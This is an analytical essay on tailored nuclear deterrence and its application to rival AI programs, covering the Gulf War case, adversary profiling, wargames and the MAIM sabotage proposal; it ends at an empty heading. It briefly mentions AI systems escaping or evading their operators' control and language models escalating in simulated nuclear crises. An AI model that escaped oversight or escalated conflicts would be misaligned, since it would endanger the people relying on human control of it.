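US Strategic Command illustrates the whole model with the Gulf War. Saddam Hussein's forces had often used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s, and Iraq still had large stocks in 1991, but it used none against the US-led coalition that drove its army out of Kuwait.

The concept depicts Saddam's decision about using chemical weapons as a pair of scales, with the benefits on one side and the costs on the other. The consequences of restraint are the pivot, which changes how heavily each side weighs. Saddam could have hoped that chemical weapons would slow the coalition's advance, kill many of its soldiers and frighten some of its members into leaving. The United States reduced the likely benefits by deploying defenses against Iraq's Scud missiles. President George H. W. Bush's letter, with its implied nuclear threat, raised the likely costs. The coalition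 also declared that it was fighting only to free Kuwait, which suggested that Saddam could lose the war and keep his government.

President Bush's letter forbids the use of chemical weapons, the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields, and terrorism against coalition members, and it attaches the same threat to all of these acts. The White House released the official text, which is printed in Fitzwater (1991), *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on President Bush's Letter*. The concept, however, quotes the letter as if its warning concerned chemical weapons alone.

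Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, refused to take the letter. According to an account broadcast by PBS, it lay on the table in Geneva through about seven hours of talks until Secretary of State James Baker carried it back to his room. Saddam may still have learned what it said, because the White House published the text on January 12, five days before the bombing began. Buch and Sagan (2013), in *Why Saddam never used chemical arms*, report that Baker also warned Aziz in person that the American objective would become "the elimination of the current Iraqi regime" if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons.

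The promise of a limited war was also less clear than the concept suggests. Bush's letter said that "the future of Iraq" was at issue. In *The President's News Conference on the Persian Gulf Crisis* (January 9, 1991), a reporter asked whether Saddam was wrong to think he could survive in power after a military defeat, and Bush answered that Saddam was wrong in all his assumptions about a war. When another reporter asked whether Saddam would be killed, Bush declined to say. Baker had earlier threatened to overthrow Saddam if Iraq did not leave Kuwait. Buch and Sagan point out that a threat of overthrow cannot deter chemical attacks if it applies whether or not those attacks occur.

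### Whether the nuclear threat restrained Saddam

Bush, Baker and General Colin Powell, then the top US military officer, were among those who later disowned the nuclear threat, but Saddam could not have known in January 1991 that it was a bluff. Sagan, in *The Commitment Trap* (2000), raises a separate objection to such hints. They may make an attack less likely, but if one comes anyway, a president may feel compelled to use nuclear weapons so that the warning does not look empty.

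The model depends on what Saddam believed. US forces captured recordings and papers from his government after the 2003 invasion, and some show that he took the threat of nuclear attack seriously. Trench Art's *Saddam Hussein Seriously Feared a U.S. Nuclear Strike During the Gulf War* quotes a recording made a month before he invaded Kuwait, in which he told advisers that the Americans or British would use atomic weapons against him "if the going gets hard". *Iraq versus the United States*, a book chapter based on such records, finds that Iraqi leaders prepared for a nuclear strike in case they had misjudged what would provoke one. They were apparently thinking about the American threshold for nuclear use, as the model would predict.

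But Saddam then said in that recording that he would have to use his chemical and biological weapons because he had nothing else. Fear of a nuclear attack gave him a reason to keep these weapons ready. Buch and Sagan argue that he saw them as a final reserve, meant to deter nuclear, chemical or biological attacks on Iraq and to keep the coalition away from Baghdad. In mid-January, days after Baker's warning, Saddam told his air force commander and his son-in-law to have the warheads and bombs available. He named Riyadh, Jeddah and the cities of Israel as targets, and said that Iraq would use the weapons only if "there is a great necessity". After his capture, he told interrogators that Iraq had not used the weapons because its sovereignty had not been at risk.

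At the same meeting, Saddam arranged for someone else to give the order if his commanders stopped hearing from him. This weakens the assumption of a deliberate decision, because bombing that killed Saddam, or merely cut him off, could have left the choice to someone the American messages had not addressed.

The best evidence against the letter's importance is that Saddam set the oil fields on fire, even though Bush had attached the same threat to destroying them. This evidence is not conclusive, because Saddam could reasonably have thought that the United States was much less likely to retaliate massively for burning wells than for gassing soldiers. In the formula, q may have differed between the two acts even though the letter made no distinction.

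Researchers who have used the captured records disagree about how much credit American threats deserve. Golov (2013), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, concludes that US and Israeli deterrence played only a minimal role, though he is writing about attacks on Israel, while the concept is about attacks on coalition troops. The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents What We Now Know About Saddam's Iraq* includes the opposite judgment, that deterrence succeeded because of several factors rather than any single policy.

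Other explanations involve no threat. A US officer quoted in the US Marine Corps' *Anthology and Annotated Bibliography* mentions speculation that the chemicals had degraded and that Iraq could not replace them because coalition aircraft had bombed its factories. The officer concludes, "I'll never know the answer to that question." But the Washington Institute notes that Hussein Kamel, the head of Iraq's weapons programs, told Saddam in January 1991 that all the chemical and biological weapons were ready.

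Kamel's assurance is weak evidence about the weapons, because Saddam's subordinates had good reason to tell him what he wanted to hear, but it is better evidence about Saddam's beliefs. Saddam told advisers, wrongly, that his chemical arsenal was 200 times as powerful as it had been in the war with Iran. If he believed this, he is unlikely to have held back because he thought the weapons would fail. Missile defenses and the bombing of his factories don't seem to have shaken his confidence much.

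### What the case can prove

The records best fit the explanation that Saddam was keeping the weapons to use if his government was attacked. The coalition stopped before it reached Baghdad, so restraint remained tolerable and he never had to choose between using the weapons and losing power. This supports the doctrine's emphasis on the consequences of restraint more than it supports the view that the nuclear threat deterred him.

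Events in 2003 support the same conclusion. *Iraq versus the United States* recounts that Iraq gave in to most American demands before that war but chose to fight once it was clear that Washington would accept only a new government. Saddam no longer had anything to gain from restraint. Iraq had no chemical stockpile by then, so the second war cannot show whether he would have used one.

Even for 1991, the evidence does not show that Iraq held back because of American promises. Bush had been vague about Saddam's survival, and Saddam may have relied on what he could see the coalition's army doing. Iraqi leaders believed that their own chemical and biological weapons had helped to keep the Americans out of Baghdad, according to the CIA's later report on Iraq's weapons, which Buch and Sagan quote. If the coalition never intended to go further than Kuwait, the Iraqis were mistaken, and Americans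 who credit the threat in Bush's letter for Iraq's restraint could be making the same error.

The case also cannot confirm the model, because an analyst who is free to choose p, B, q, C and R after the event can explain either outcome. Schaub recognizes this danger in all models of rational choice and suggests assuming that a leader's preferences stay fairly stable, then checking them against other decisions. The burning oil fields and the 2003 war are useful because they let an analyst test a claim about Saddam's priorities against choices it was not designed to explain.

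US Strategic Command pictures an adversary's decision as a set of scales, but it considers it virtually impossible to identify the point at which deterrence will fail. It tells analysts to look for measures that push an adversary toward restraint without trying to predict what the adversary will do. It also warns that the United States may be unable to tell which of its actions deterred an adversary, or whether deterrence was the reason for the adversary's restraint, and that this could create false confidence in past methods. That warning applies to its own account of the 1991 Gulf War. The case is good evidence that a ruler who had used chemical weapons for years could set conditions for using them and hold back while losing a war, but it is poor evidence that a hint of nuclear retaliation will produce the same restraint in someone else.

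## What must be known about a leader and how far it can be known

Strategic Command's model depends on what an adversary believes, so planners need a way to find this out. They record their findings in an adversary profile, a working assessment of who makes decisions in a rival state, what those people value and how they judge risk. Advocates and critics of tailoring agree that no profile will ever be complete, but disagree about how much a government should risk on an incomplete one.

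### What a profile contains

A profile starts with what the leaders value, in general and in the current dispute. Ideology is only a rough guide. Faris points out that Soviet and Cuban leaders shared a cause in 1962 but disagreed about whether using nuclear weapons against the United States was reasonable. Religion can change a leader's calculations more completely. A leader who believes God decides battles may not care that the enemy is stronger, and may think offending God by giving way would be worse than anything Washington could do.

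Planners also need to know who makes the decision and who carries it out. The prospect of a war crimes trial may do little to deter a president but strongly deter the officer who would fire chemical shells.

Planners also need to know what leaders believe is at stake, which differs from one dispute to the next. Chinese leaders may care more about Taiwan than American leaders do, and a profile that accurately describes their resolve there could mislead planners about another dispute. Leaders' willingness to take risks can also vary between disputes.

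Whether a leader can back down is easy to overlook. A leader who has promised victory in public, or whose generals would remove anyone who retreated, may fully understand a threat and still be unable to give in to it.

The last part of a profile is the adversary's view of what Americans want, what they would risk and whether they keep their word. This view changes with events. American threats were probably more believable in October 2002 than in December 2006, when the US Army looked bogged down in Iraq. Two governments can also learn opposite lessons from the same event. The overthrow of Saddam Hussein may have helped persuade Libya to give up its nuclear program, while some analysts think it made North Korea and Iran more determined to have one.

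Spies, defectors and intercepted messages can answer some of these questions, but others have no answer yet because the leader has not faced the choice. When evidence runs out, analysts tend to fill the gap with their own reasoning, which is how mirror-imaging usually happens. It is hard to notice because an analyst's own way of weighing things feels like common sense. The opposite mistake is to assume that a foreign leader is too strange to have ordinary fears. Researchers have developed methods that require analysts to write down their guesses so that others can challenge them.

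### The operational code

One method is to work out a leader's basic beliefs about politics. Leites (1950) tried this in *The Operational Code of the Politburo*, using the writings of Lenin and Stalin to study the committee that ruled the Soviet Union. According to *Individual Leaders and the State*, he found that the Politburo's members saw the political world as very hostile, feared annihilation and sought power and control.

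Leites had described one group. George (1967), in *The "Operational Code"*, turned Leites's approach into questions that any political leader has to answer somehow. Some are philosophical, such as whether politics is basically a matter of harmony or of conflict, and what one's opponents are like. Others concern means and goals, such as how to choose an aim and pursue it. Because the questions stay the same, an analyst can compare two leaders, or one leader at two dates.

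A leader's beliefs about politics affect how deterrence works on them. A leader who thinks politics is permanent conflict will probably read a promise of good treatment as a trick, so planners would have to back it with something the leader can see. A leader who believes history is moving the right way can be patient, which makes restraint easier to accept.

An obvious weakness of the method is that leaders write and speak to persuade, and others often draft their words. Lenin had also been dead for 26 years when Leites finished his study, so his writings could reveal the thinking of the men in office in 1950 only if those men had absorbed them. And an operational code can narrow the range of likely responses but not identify a single one, because a leader who believes that enemies are ruthless might attack early, arm heavily or retreat when outmatched.

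### The decision matrix

A second method starts from a particular choice. *Deterrence in the 21st Century* (Chesser 2007) collects the results of a 120-day project for Strategic Command that drew on well over a hundred people from government, industry and universities. The general who requested the project told the team not to view adversaries from an American perspective. The project centered on a matrix designed by Allison Astorino-Courtois of the research company NSI.

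The analyst lists the options the leader thinks are available and the responses the leader expects from the United States. Each combination is an outcome and gets a row in a table, with a column for each of the leader's interests. The analyst ranks the outcomes separately for each interest, as the leader would, and adds up the ranks. The outcome with the highest total should be the leader's favorite.

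Here is an invented example, in which a ruler is deciding whether to test a missile. A rank of 4 is best.

| Outcome | Control at home | Military strength | Economy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test, no new sanctions | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| Test, new sanctions | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Hold back, no new sanctions | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Hold back, new sanctions anyway | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

If the ruler expects sanctions only after a test, holding back scores 8 and testing scores 7. If the ruler expects sanctions either way, testing scores 7 and holding back scores 4. As with the oil embargo on Japan, the threat deters only if holding back would avert the sanctions, and a planner can see this quickly from the matrix. The project calls such pressure points "influence levers". Analysts are then supposed to test each lever against other evidence and run the proposed American action through the matrix again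 to check that it still works.

The matrix starts by giving every interest equal weight, because analysts seldom have reliable information about which ones matter most. That is a reasonable start, but the result can depend on the weights. If control at home counts three times as much as each of the others, testing under sanctions beats holding back without them by 13 to 12. An analyst can also change the weights by accident. Splitting "control at home" into control of the party and control of the army, with the same ranks for both, would produce a tie at 10. Ranks also don't show how much outcomes differ, so the step from 2 to 1 might be a slight inconvenience or a famine.

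The project acknowledged that its models had limits, comparing them to hurricane forecasts, which can give a range of places where a storm may land but not the exact spot. It also acknowledged that its checklist for describing a society left out language and history, which are large omissions in a tool meant to stop Americans from assuming that everyone thinks as they do.

Their work on North Korea shows how hard it is to learn a leader's motives from behavior. The team compared the dates of North Korean provocations and Western concessions, and found a cycle in which concessions followed provocations and led to more of them. They concluded that North Korea had no incentive to stop and that concessions were unlikely to deter missile tests. This may be right, but the same pattern would appear if Western governments made concessions whenever they expected trouble, and the dates cannot show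 what North Korea would have done without them.

### Three problems with a close fit

Christopher Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state who now teaches at Missouri State University, has made the most searching recent criticism of tailored deterrence. In his 2026 essay *Conceptual Challenges of “Tailoring” Nuclear Deterrence*, he agrees that more tailoring is generally better than less, but sees three problems that limit how far it can go.

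Ford calls the first problem fidelity. To fit a threat closely to one leader, planners would need to understand the temperament, intelligence, stubbornness and mental health of that leader and of everyone else who matters in a nuclear decision. They would also need to know the habits and assumptions these people bring to the facts. Ford calls knowledge this detailed "a fantasy". Planners can be sure that some of their beliefs about an adversary are wrong, but they cannot know which ones.

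Ford therefore wants planners to "satisfice", the economist Herbert Simon's term for choosing something that is good enough across many possibilities over something that is best for one. Suppose one threat has a 95 percent chance of deterring a leader if the profile is right and a 20 percent chance if it is wrong, while a blunter threat has a 70 percent chance either way. The closely fitted threat is more likely to work only if planners are more than two-thirds sure of the profile. A 1974 RAND study took a similar approach, examining how American nuclear forces might deter the Soviet Union under four different sets of assumptions about how Soviet leaders made decisions, though Ford doesn't know whether anyone in power used such work.

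The second problem, temporality, is that leaders and circumstances change faster than weapons do. A threat designed for Stalin might not have suited Khrushchev or Gorbachev. A leader can also change in office or appoint new advisers, and Ford points to the two Trump administrations as evidence that advisers matter. Nuclear forces, by contrast, can take decades to build. After the Cold War the United States cut its arsenal to suit a Russia that no longer seemed threatening, and it let its weapons factories run down. It now plans to make 80 plutonium cores for warheads each year, compared with 1,000 to 2,000 a year at the Cold War peak. Most of its ability to expand the deployed force quickly comes from retired warheads it kept in storage. Ford observes that it has this flexibility because it did not tailor its arsenal too closely to the needs of the 1990s.

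The third difficulty is that the United States has only one nuclear force to deter Russia, China and everyone else. Ford compares an arsenal to a suit, which a good tailor can fit to one customer but not to several people of different sizes. The United States could in principle work out what deterring each adversary requires and add the requirements together, but Ford thinks this would cost too much. Adversaries also respond to one another, so a change meant for one may prompt another to build more weapons, and that may unsettle a third.

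Temporality and plurality are most serious for hardware. A president can change a message, a sanction or a promise within days, and Ford accepts that planners should keep tailoring those. Fidelity is just as much a problem for words as for weapons, because a speech based on a mistaken profile will fail however quickly someone can rewrite it. A threat against an AI program would probably depend less on new warheads than on tools a government can adjust, but it would have to keep up with a program that changes in months.

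### A surplus as the remedy

Ford would tailor how the United States uses its nuclear forces and talks about them, but would stop trying to fit the arsenal itself to any particular adversary. He would build a larger and more varied force than any single profile requires, with spare factory capacity in case the need grows. He calls this "Bargaining and Deterrent Arsenal Super-Sufficiency" (BaDASS).

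A surplus protects the United States against finding out too late that it cannot threaten what a leader values. It does much less for a planner who has misjudged whether the leader can back down or believes American promises. It may even add to the danger, because a force large enough to suit every profile could look to a nervous adversary like preparation for a first strike, which would make waiting seem riskier. Ford acknowledges in a footnote that adversaries adjust to each other in unpredictable ways, but he doesn't count this among the drawbacks of his remedy.

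Ford also doubts that the United States has ever fully practised the tailored deterrence it advocates. He defines full tailoring as identifying what an adversary most fears losing, arranging forces and plans to be able to destroy it in "any and all circumstances", and telling the adversary so. He knows of no case in which American leaders did all of this. Presidential Directive 59 seems to come fairly close, since Carter's officials decided what Soviet leaders valued most and planned to threaten it. But Ford's standard is so demanding, particularly in covering all circumstances, that failure to meet it is little evidence of whether partial tailoring helped.

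### Payne's reply and his test questions

In an essay published alongside Ford's, Payne concedes most of Ford's argument. He accepts that knowledge of an opponent will always be incomplete and that applying it is an art. The achievable aim, in his view, is to make fewer mistakes. He adds that governments already make plans without knowing some important facts, such as exactly how many nuclear weapons Russia, China and North Korea have.

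Payne considers it already well known that opponents are difficult to understand and that knowledge about them is difficult to use. Among the works he cites on these difficulties is Sean Larkin's *The Limits of Tailored Deterrence*, a 2011 article in the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*. Faris cites the same article when she accepts that some opponents will be harder to read than others. Advocates of tailoring therefore treat these difficulties as a limit on what the doctrine can be expected to achieve, not as a reason to abandon it.

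To help planners recognize opponents whom no threat will deter, Payne proposes several questions:

- Do we know whom we need to reach, and can we reach them reliably?
- Do they understand our red lines, and do they fear what we have threatened?
- Do they believe that we are able and willing to carry it out?
- Do they have the "space" in their decision-making to stand down?

One "no" answer makes deterrence less likely to work. If there are several, another strategy should probably come first, and in some cases only physical control of the opponent will work.

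Payne uses "space" to mean that the leader is pragmatic enough to give up the goal, even grudgingly, and feels free to do so. Honor, ideology, faith or fear of being attacked first can remove that freedom, and then the threat won't deter the leader, however severe it is. Payne's examples include the islanders of Melos, who refused to submit to Athens in 416 BC, and the Arab leaders who went to war with Israel in 1973.

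This partly avoids Ford's fidelity problem, since it takes less knowledge to see that a leader is cornered than to predict exactly what the leader will do. But the examples come from hindsight, and Payne does not show that anyone could have answered the questions correctly at the time. His list also includes Saddam Hussein, who in 1991 refused to leave Kuwait under threat of war, then held back his chemical weapons while losing that war. He apparently had room to refrain from using the weapons but not to withdraw. Planners should therefore ask whether a leader has room to refrain from each act they want to prevent, and avoid labeling the leader undeterrable.

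Payne says less about the danger of wrongly deciding that an opponent is immune to threats. This mistake could be as lethal as trusting deterrence too much, because it gives a government a reason to attack first and start a war that a threat might have prevented.

### Why peace proves so little

Nobody can settle these arguments by checking whether tailored threats have worked better than blunt ones. Few secret files are available, but the more basic problem is that an outside observer cannot tell why a rival did not attack. The threat may have stopped it, or it may never have meant to attack, lacked the means, or put the attack off for reasons of its own.

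A year without an attack is weak evidence that a threat deters a rival. Suppose, for illustration, that an undeterred rival has a 10 percent chance of attacking each year. If the American threat is useless, Washington will see a quiet year 90 percent of the time. If the threat prevents nine attacks out of ten, it will see one 99 percent of the time. An official who started out 50 percent confident in the threat should therefore be only about 72 percent confident after ten quiet years. If the undeterred rival's yearly chance of attacking were just 1 percent, ten quiet years would raise the official's confidence only to 52 percent.

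A single attack would be far more informative. In the first case, an undecided official who saw one in the first year should be only about 9 percent confident that the threat works. Failures of deterrence are therefore easier to identify from history than successes. Captured records can help, as they did for Iraq, but they usually become available only after a government has fallen, and historians may still disagree about how to interpret them.

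### What wargames can and cannot show

Researchers have tried to get around this by setting up games in which they can watch people make decisions. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) describes Tantalus, a game that scientists at Sandia National Laboratories and the University of California, Berkeley, developed to study deterrence. Sandia Lab News (2024) reports that the team spent a year studying the subject before building a prototype and releasing the game to the public.

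Three players run rival states. In each round, a player can invest in their own state or attack another one with conventional, cyber or nuclear weapons. Unusually, players first choose an action in private and then receive any threats the others have made. A player whose planned action would trigger a threat may change the plan before it takes effect. The researchers can therefore see someone plan an attack, receive a threat and call the attack off, which historians almost never can. They collected data from 394 games with 1,090 players.

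Players were less likely to change their plans when the threatened punishment was a cyberattack than when it was a nuclear one. They were about as likely to abandon a planned cyberattack as a planned conventional attack. Yet they made far fewer threats when they faced possible cyberattacks, as though they thought such attacks were inevitable. Booth and Reddie conclude that governments may be neglecting an effective tool. They report the direction of these effects but not their size, so a reader can't tell how often a threat changed a player's plans.

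*Wargames as Data* (2023), an earlier paper on wargaming, suggests one reason players might stay silent. It found, in preliminary results, that players may be less willing to make a threat that would reveal something about a cyber capability. However, this finding concerns threats to use cyber weapons, while Booth and Reddie's puzzle is about threats made to prevent their use.

The game's rules also affect what we can learn from it. The Nuclear Science and Security Consortium's *Understanding Deterrence in Cyber Space* (2022) describes an early version in which players had to pay to make a threat and gained an advantage in retaliating if someone ignored it. If the later version kept that rule, players had good reason to believe threats. Outside the game, threats are harder to believe because retaliation often hurts the country that carries it out. As Booth and Reddie describe the game, players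 could revise their plans only after receiving a relevant threat, so a few may have changed course because they had a chance to reconsider. That would make all threats look more effective than they were, but it should not much affect comparisons between them.

A bigger difficulty for tailoring is that the game's designers decide what players want. In the early version, everyone earned points under the same scheme, based on how well their state did on its own and compared with the others. An analyst profiling a real leader has to discover what that leader values, which may include God, a place in history or the loyalty of a general. Tantalus players didn't face the risk of a coup, as a real leader might. The consortium also warns that players may act a part, settle for a good-enough result or behave differently in the last round.

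Booth and Reddie acknowledge that game results may not carry over to real policymakers, but argue that the alternative is often no data at all. In lecture slides, Reddie (2024) lists the difference between elite and ordinary players as a question for further research. Even a game played only by cabinet ministers would mostly show how ministers behave on average, while a threat tailored to one leader depends on correctly predicting how that leader differs from the average.

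Results can depend heavily on who is playing. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put language models in charge of states in simulated nuclear crises. The opposing model de-escalated after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from threats upward. The few successes came when the model making the threat had already shown that it would follow through. One model was so consistently restrained that its opponents expected no aggressive response and therefore escalated. The results are not directly comparable with those of Tantalus, which had different rules, and they are evidence about the models rather than heads of government.

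A researcher could ask the players in a game, human or AI, to imitate a particular leader. But the players would need a description of that leader, and if it came from the analysts' profile, the game would show what the profile implies, but not whether the profile is accurate.

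## What a threat against an AI program would forbid

Anyone who makes a deterrent threat has to specify the act they want to stop. US strategists talk of "deterring" a state from using a weapon and "dissuading" it from acquiring one. Destroying the weapon or blocking its delivery is prevention, which works whether or not the state's leaders change their minds.

A government can tolerate an enemy's stockpile of chemical shells and forbid only their use. A government that fears a rival's AI program may not think it can wait until the system is used. A state might be able to use superintelligence within days of finishing it, and a system that escaped its operators' control could do harm without anyone deciding to use it. Most people who propose threats against AI programs therefore want to stop states from building such systems. In US doctrine this is dissuasion, although nearly everyone in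 the AI debate calls it deterrence.

Against a program that is already running, such a threat is closer to compellence. If China demanded that American companies stop training better models, the companies would have to abandon work on which they have spent billions of dollars. They would give up much less if China only warned them against moving that work into hidden bunkers. How much the adversary has to give up therefore depends on the red line. A warning can also become a demand to stop if the program reaches the forbidden step before the other government finishes drafting its threat.

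### Four possible red lines

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay on the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), lists seven conditions for deterring a rival's AI program. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development. Three of the conditions concern the red line. The rival must be unable to do the unwanted thing without crossing it, and the deterring government must be able to monitor that line and explain it clearly. The government must also have the means and the will to act, the threatened penalty must outweigh the rival's expected gain, and the rival must respond to incentives at all.

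Under Strategic Command's model, someone must also decide to cross the line. The crossing must also come early enough for a response to make a difference. Four candidate lines meet these requirements to quite different degrees.

| Red line | Can a rival see it? | Does someone decide to cross it? | Does it come early enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very large training run | The building, but not the work inside | Yes | Yes, and perhaps too early |
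| AI research run largely by AI | With difficulty | Not necessarily | Only just |
| Using AI against nuclear forces | Often not until it has happened | Yes | Possibly not |
| Concealing a program | Only if the concealment is imperfect | Yes | Yes |

A company's executives have to approve a very large training run. Satellites can show the data center, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The size of the run is also an unreliable guide to the model's abilities. MIRI points out that developers have not been able to predict, for example, how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and that they can improve a model considerably after its main training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which cost much less to develop than the leading American models. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence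 Has an Observability Problem* (2025), R1 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

Governments would also have to keep lowering any limit on the size of training runs. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, after two years a run one-ninth the size of the original limit would be enough, and many more companies could afford it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) considers it plausible that the computing needed for dangerous abilities will start high and fall quickly. A limit on large runs would forbid many harmless commercial models and might still miss a dangerous one.

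MIRI quotes Hendrycks suggesting a red line closer to the danger, a "fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research". He expects such an effort to take months and thinks rivals could detect and disrupt it. A comment defending MAIM, posted under Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, explains that this step matters more than others because, if automated research makes progress much faster, a lead of a few months can turn into a large gap in capability.

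But companies approach full automation of AI research gradually. METR estimates that AI assistance already accounts for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. An engineer may start by checking every change an AI makes and end up checking hardly any, without anyone ever deciding to remove humans from the work. From abroad, this all looks like ordinary software development. A threat against fully automated research would at least forbid something definite, but MIRI thinks it would leave almost no margin for error. A threat against largely automated research would apply earlier, but American companies could reasonably reply that their research was already largely automated before the threat was made.

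Using AI against another state's nuclear forces is the closest equivalent to firing a weapon. A government might use it to track missile submarines or to break into the systems that carry launch orders. Somebody would have to order this, and other leaders would readily believe that a nuclear power would retaliate for it. But the attacker would work in secret, and a successful attack might leave the victim with little to retaliate with. Delaney doubts in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that even artificial superintelligence (ASI) could fully disarm a nuclear power, at least at first. Governments can cut their command systems off from outside networks, and dozens of warheads might survive an attempt to disable them all. If Delaney is right, the threat of nuclear retaliation would still restrain a state that had already built ASI.

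Concealing a program takes deliberate effort and usually starts early, because a hidden data center takes a long time to build. Concealment also undermines every other red line, since a government cannot enforce a limit on work it cannot see. Barnett and Scher suggest that states might agree not to put data centers in bunkers or on submarines. A perfectly hidden program would escape such a rule, but it is difficult to hide a site that draws as much electricity as a city.

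A state can have innocent reasons for secrecy, however. Companies protect trade secrets, and governments want to keep terrorists from stealing powerful models. Barnett and Scher point out that security therefore has to be strong enough to stop thieves but weak enough to let rival governments watch and interfere. A state that fears an attack also has good reason to shelter its data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that if a rival hardens its program and ignores warnings and negotiations, others will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure so that nobody is tempted to attack it. If Washington followed Mazarr's advice and Beijing interpreted the hardening as Hendrycks and Khoja would, measures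 meant to discourage an attack could provoke one.

A government could combine a warning against concealment with its existing threat to retaliate for attacks on its nuclear forces. Both forbid deliberate acts. Together, they would not stop a company from openly automating its research, which is the step most likely to produce AI supremacy.

### Accidents and the choice to risk them

A threat cannot deter an accident, such as an unforeseen failure of safeguards, because there is no decision to change. Similarly, people choose each step as they gradually come to depend on AI systems, but nobody chooses the outcome.

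A threat can still deter people from choosing to take risks. A law against drunk driving can deter someone who has been drinking from getting behind the wheel, even though it cannot stop a car from skidding. Similarly, a government could threaten to respond if a rival's companies start fully automated research without human supervision, or keep running a system that has already evaded its controls. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also want to deter this kind of risk-taking, and warn that states seeking an AI monopoly "while risking a loss of control" must expect sabotage.

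A warning against reckless development might attract more support than one against supremacy. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that even a state's allies would be gravely concerned if it began an intelligence recursion, because a loss of control would threaten them too. American allies content for the United States to win the race might still object to its methods.

The threat's effect depends on how dangerous the people in charge think the work is. Those who expect a disaster already have a reason to stop, while those who think the risk is tiny will probably discount foreign warnings about it, so only the threatened response can change their decision. The threat may also lead to a worse decision, because a developer who expects sabotage next spring has a reason to finish by winter and skip some safety tests. Barnett and Scher, who both work at MIRI, argue that ending the military rivalry would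 not remove the danger, because the United States and China could credibly promise not to seek a decisive advantage over each other and still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons.

### How MAIM is supposed to work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed MAIM in March 2025. They expect sole possession of superintelligence to give a state overwhelming power. They predict that other major powers will foresee this and sabotage the leading state's project rather than wait to find out whether that state can control its system and what it will do with it. If every government expects sabotage, none should make an open bid for dominance.

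The argument also requires AI projects to be vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja say they are, because developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. In September 2025, they called security at most AI companies "remarkably lax". A company could fix some of these weaknesses, but that would take time and money while its competitors spent theirs on research.

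The responses form an escalation ladder of increasingly severe steps, from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centers, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Each step is supposed to show how serious the attacking state is and give the other side a chance to stop.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation will arise by itself but will be dangerous unless governments manage it. They want governments to explain their escalation ladders in advance, so that a rival does not mistake a limited attack for the start of a war. They also want data centers built far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and they want intelligence agencies to learn to tell a destabilizing project from a service for ordinary customers. They would discourage states from hardening their projects and eventually add inspections.

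The proposal therefore contains both a forecast and a recommendation, which readers have sometimes confused. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), separates them and estimates the forecast's probability if the United States leads and China threatens. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that Washington will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three happen is about 25 percent.

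The 25 percent is better understood as the chance that China acts and the United States also gives way. Delaney describes it as the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by six months or more, but by his definitions the first two steps already include such a delay, and their product is 42 percent. He treats the steps as largely independent, though he acknowledges that China is less likely to act if it expects fierce American retaliation. These are one researcher's judgments, but they show that someone can think each step is more likely than not and still expect the whole argument to fail.

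*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the payoffs that supporters of racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI) seem to have in mind, in order to dispute them. Each of two states gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the prospect of sabotage cut a lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2, a state would do better to hold back when its rival held back, but it would still do better to race when its rival raced, because 2 is more than 0. So even a threat that had this effect would deter racing only if each state were confident that the other was holding back.

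### Whether sabotage deters or prevents

A state that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project is trying to deter the rival, but simply destroying the project is prevention. MAIM involves both, and its defenders present it sometimes as one and sometimes as the other. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as "AI preemption" and compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear program. They add that it does not depend on retaliation, since states would attack a project because it looked dangerous, not because its owner had attacked them.

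Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, comparing AI sabotage with nuclear deterrence, list features that make nuclear retaliation dependable, including an unmistakable trigger, a known attacker and weapons likely to survive a first strike. AI sabotage lacks most of them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a policy of disrupting projects does not need to meet the standards of a policy of retaliation. They also say that the risk of sabotage discourages racing whether or not the victim can identify the saboteur.

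The reply works as long as sabotage can reliably stop a project, which MIRI doubts. Developers track a model's training closely and can go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises about superintelligence, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects and both carried on more slowly, though MIRI's essay acknowledges that this is a limited sample.

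If sabotage only delays a project, a determined state may accept the delay, and its rival will have to threaten something worse. MIRI concludes that MAIM would then shift from denial to punishment, with attacks on targets unrelated to AI. As in nuclear deterrence, the threat would then depend on harming the adversary and surviving its retaliation. Anonymous sabotage would also be a poor warning, because a company whose training run fails may blame its own software, and a government that does not know who sabotaged it cannot know which red line it crossed.

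RAND's Michael Mazarr makes a related objection. The Cold War was fairly stable because neither side could destroy the other's nuclear forces in a first strike, so neither gained by going first. MAIM would instead keep both sides ready to strike first. This objection applies even if sabotage works perfectly, because the more reliably an early attack succeeds, the more a nervous government loses by waiting.

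### Vague red lines

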